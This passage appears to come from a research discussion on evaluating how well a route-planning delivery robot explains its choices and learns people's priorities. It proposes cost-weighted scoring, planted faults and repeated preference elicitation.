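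The score should reflect how much a mistake matters. For someone with w = 0.9, getting route B instead of route A raises the cost by 3.0 under her own weights. For someone who values a minute at 1.7 disturbances, the same mistake raises the cost by only 0.3. Counting wrong routes would treat these mistakes alike. The score should also subtract something for every interruption, since a robot could otherwise do well by asking about every trip.

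Some of the trips should contain faults, such as the robot having a wrong headcount or having drawn the wrong conclusion from an earlier answer. Some participants should want a compromise like route C, which no weight would lead the robot to choose. The researchers could then see whether people notice each problem and whether they correct the right thing, for example the headcount rather than the weight.

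The hardest part is finding out what people want without relying on the method under test. Most of these studies assigned priorities to participants, which gives researchers a clear standard but doesn't test whether an explanation helps people work out their own. If participants use their own priorities, researchers could afterwards show them all the routes and their actual results, then let them choose again with real parcels and real colleagues at stake. They could repeat this some days later and with the routes presented differently. A person's choices provide a reasonable standard if they agree. If they differ, the person may not have a settled preference, and researchers should report how often this happens instead of counting every such case as the robot's mistake.
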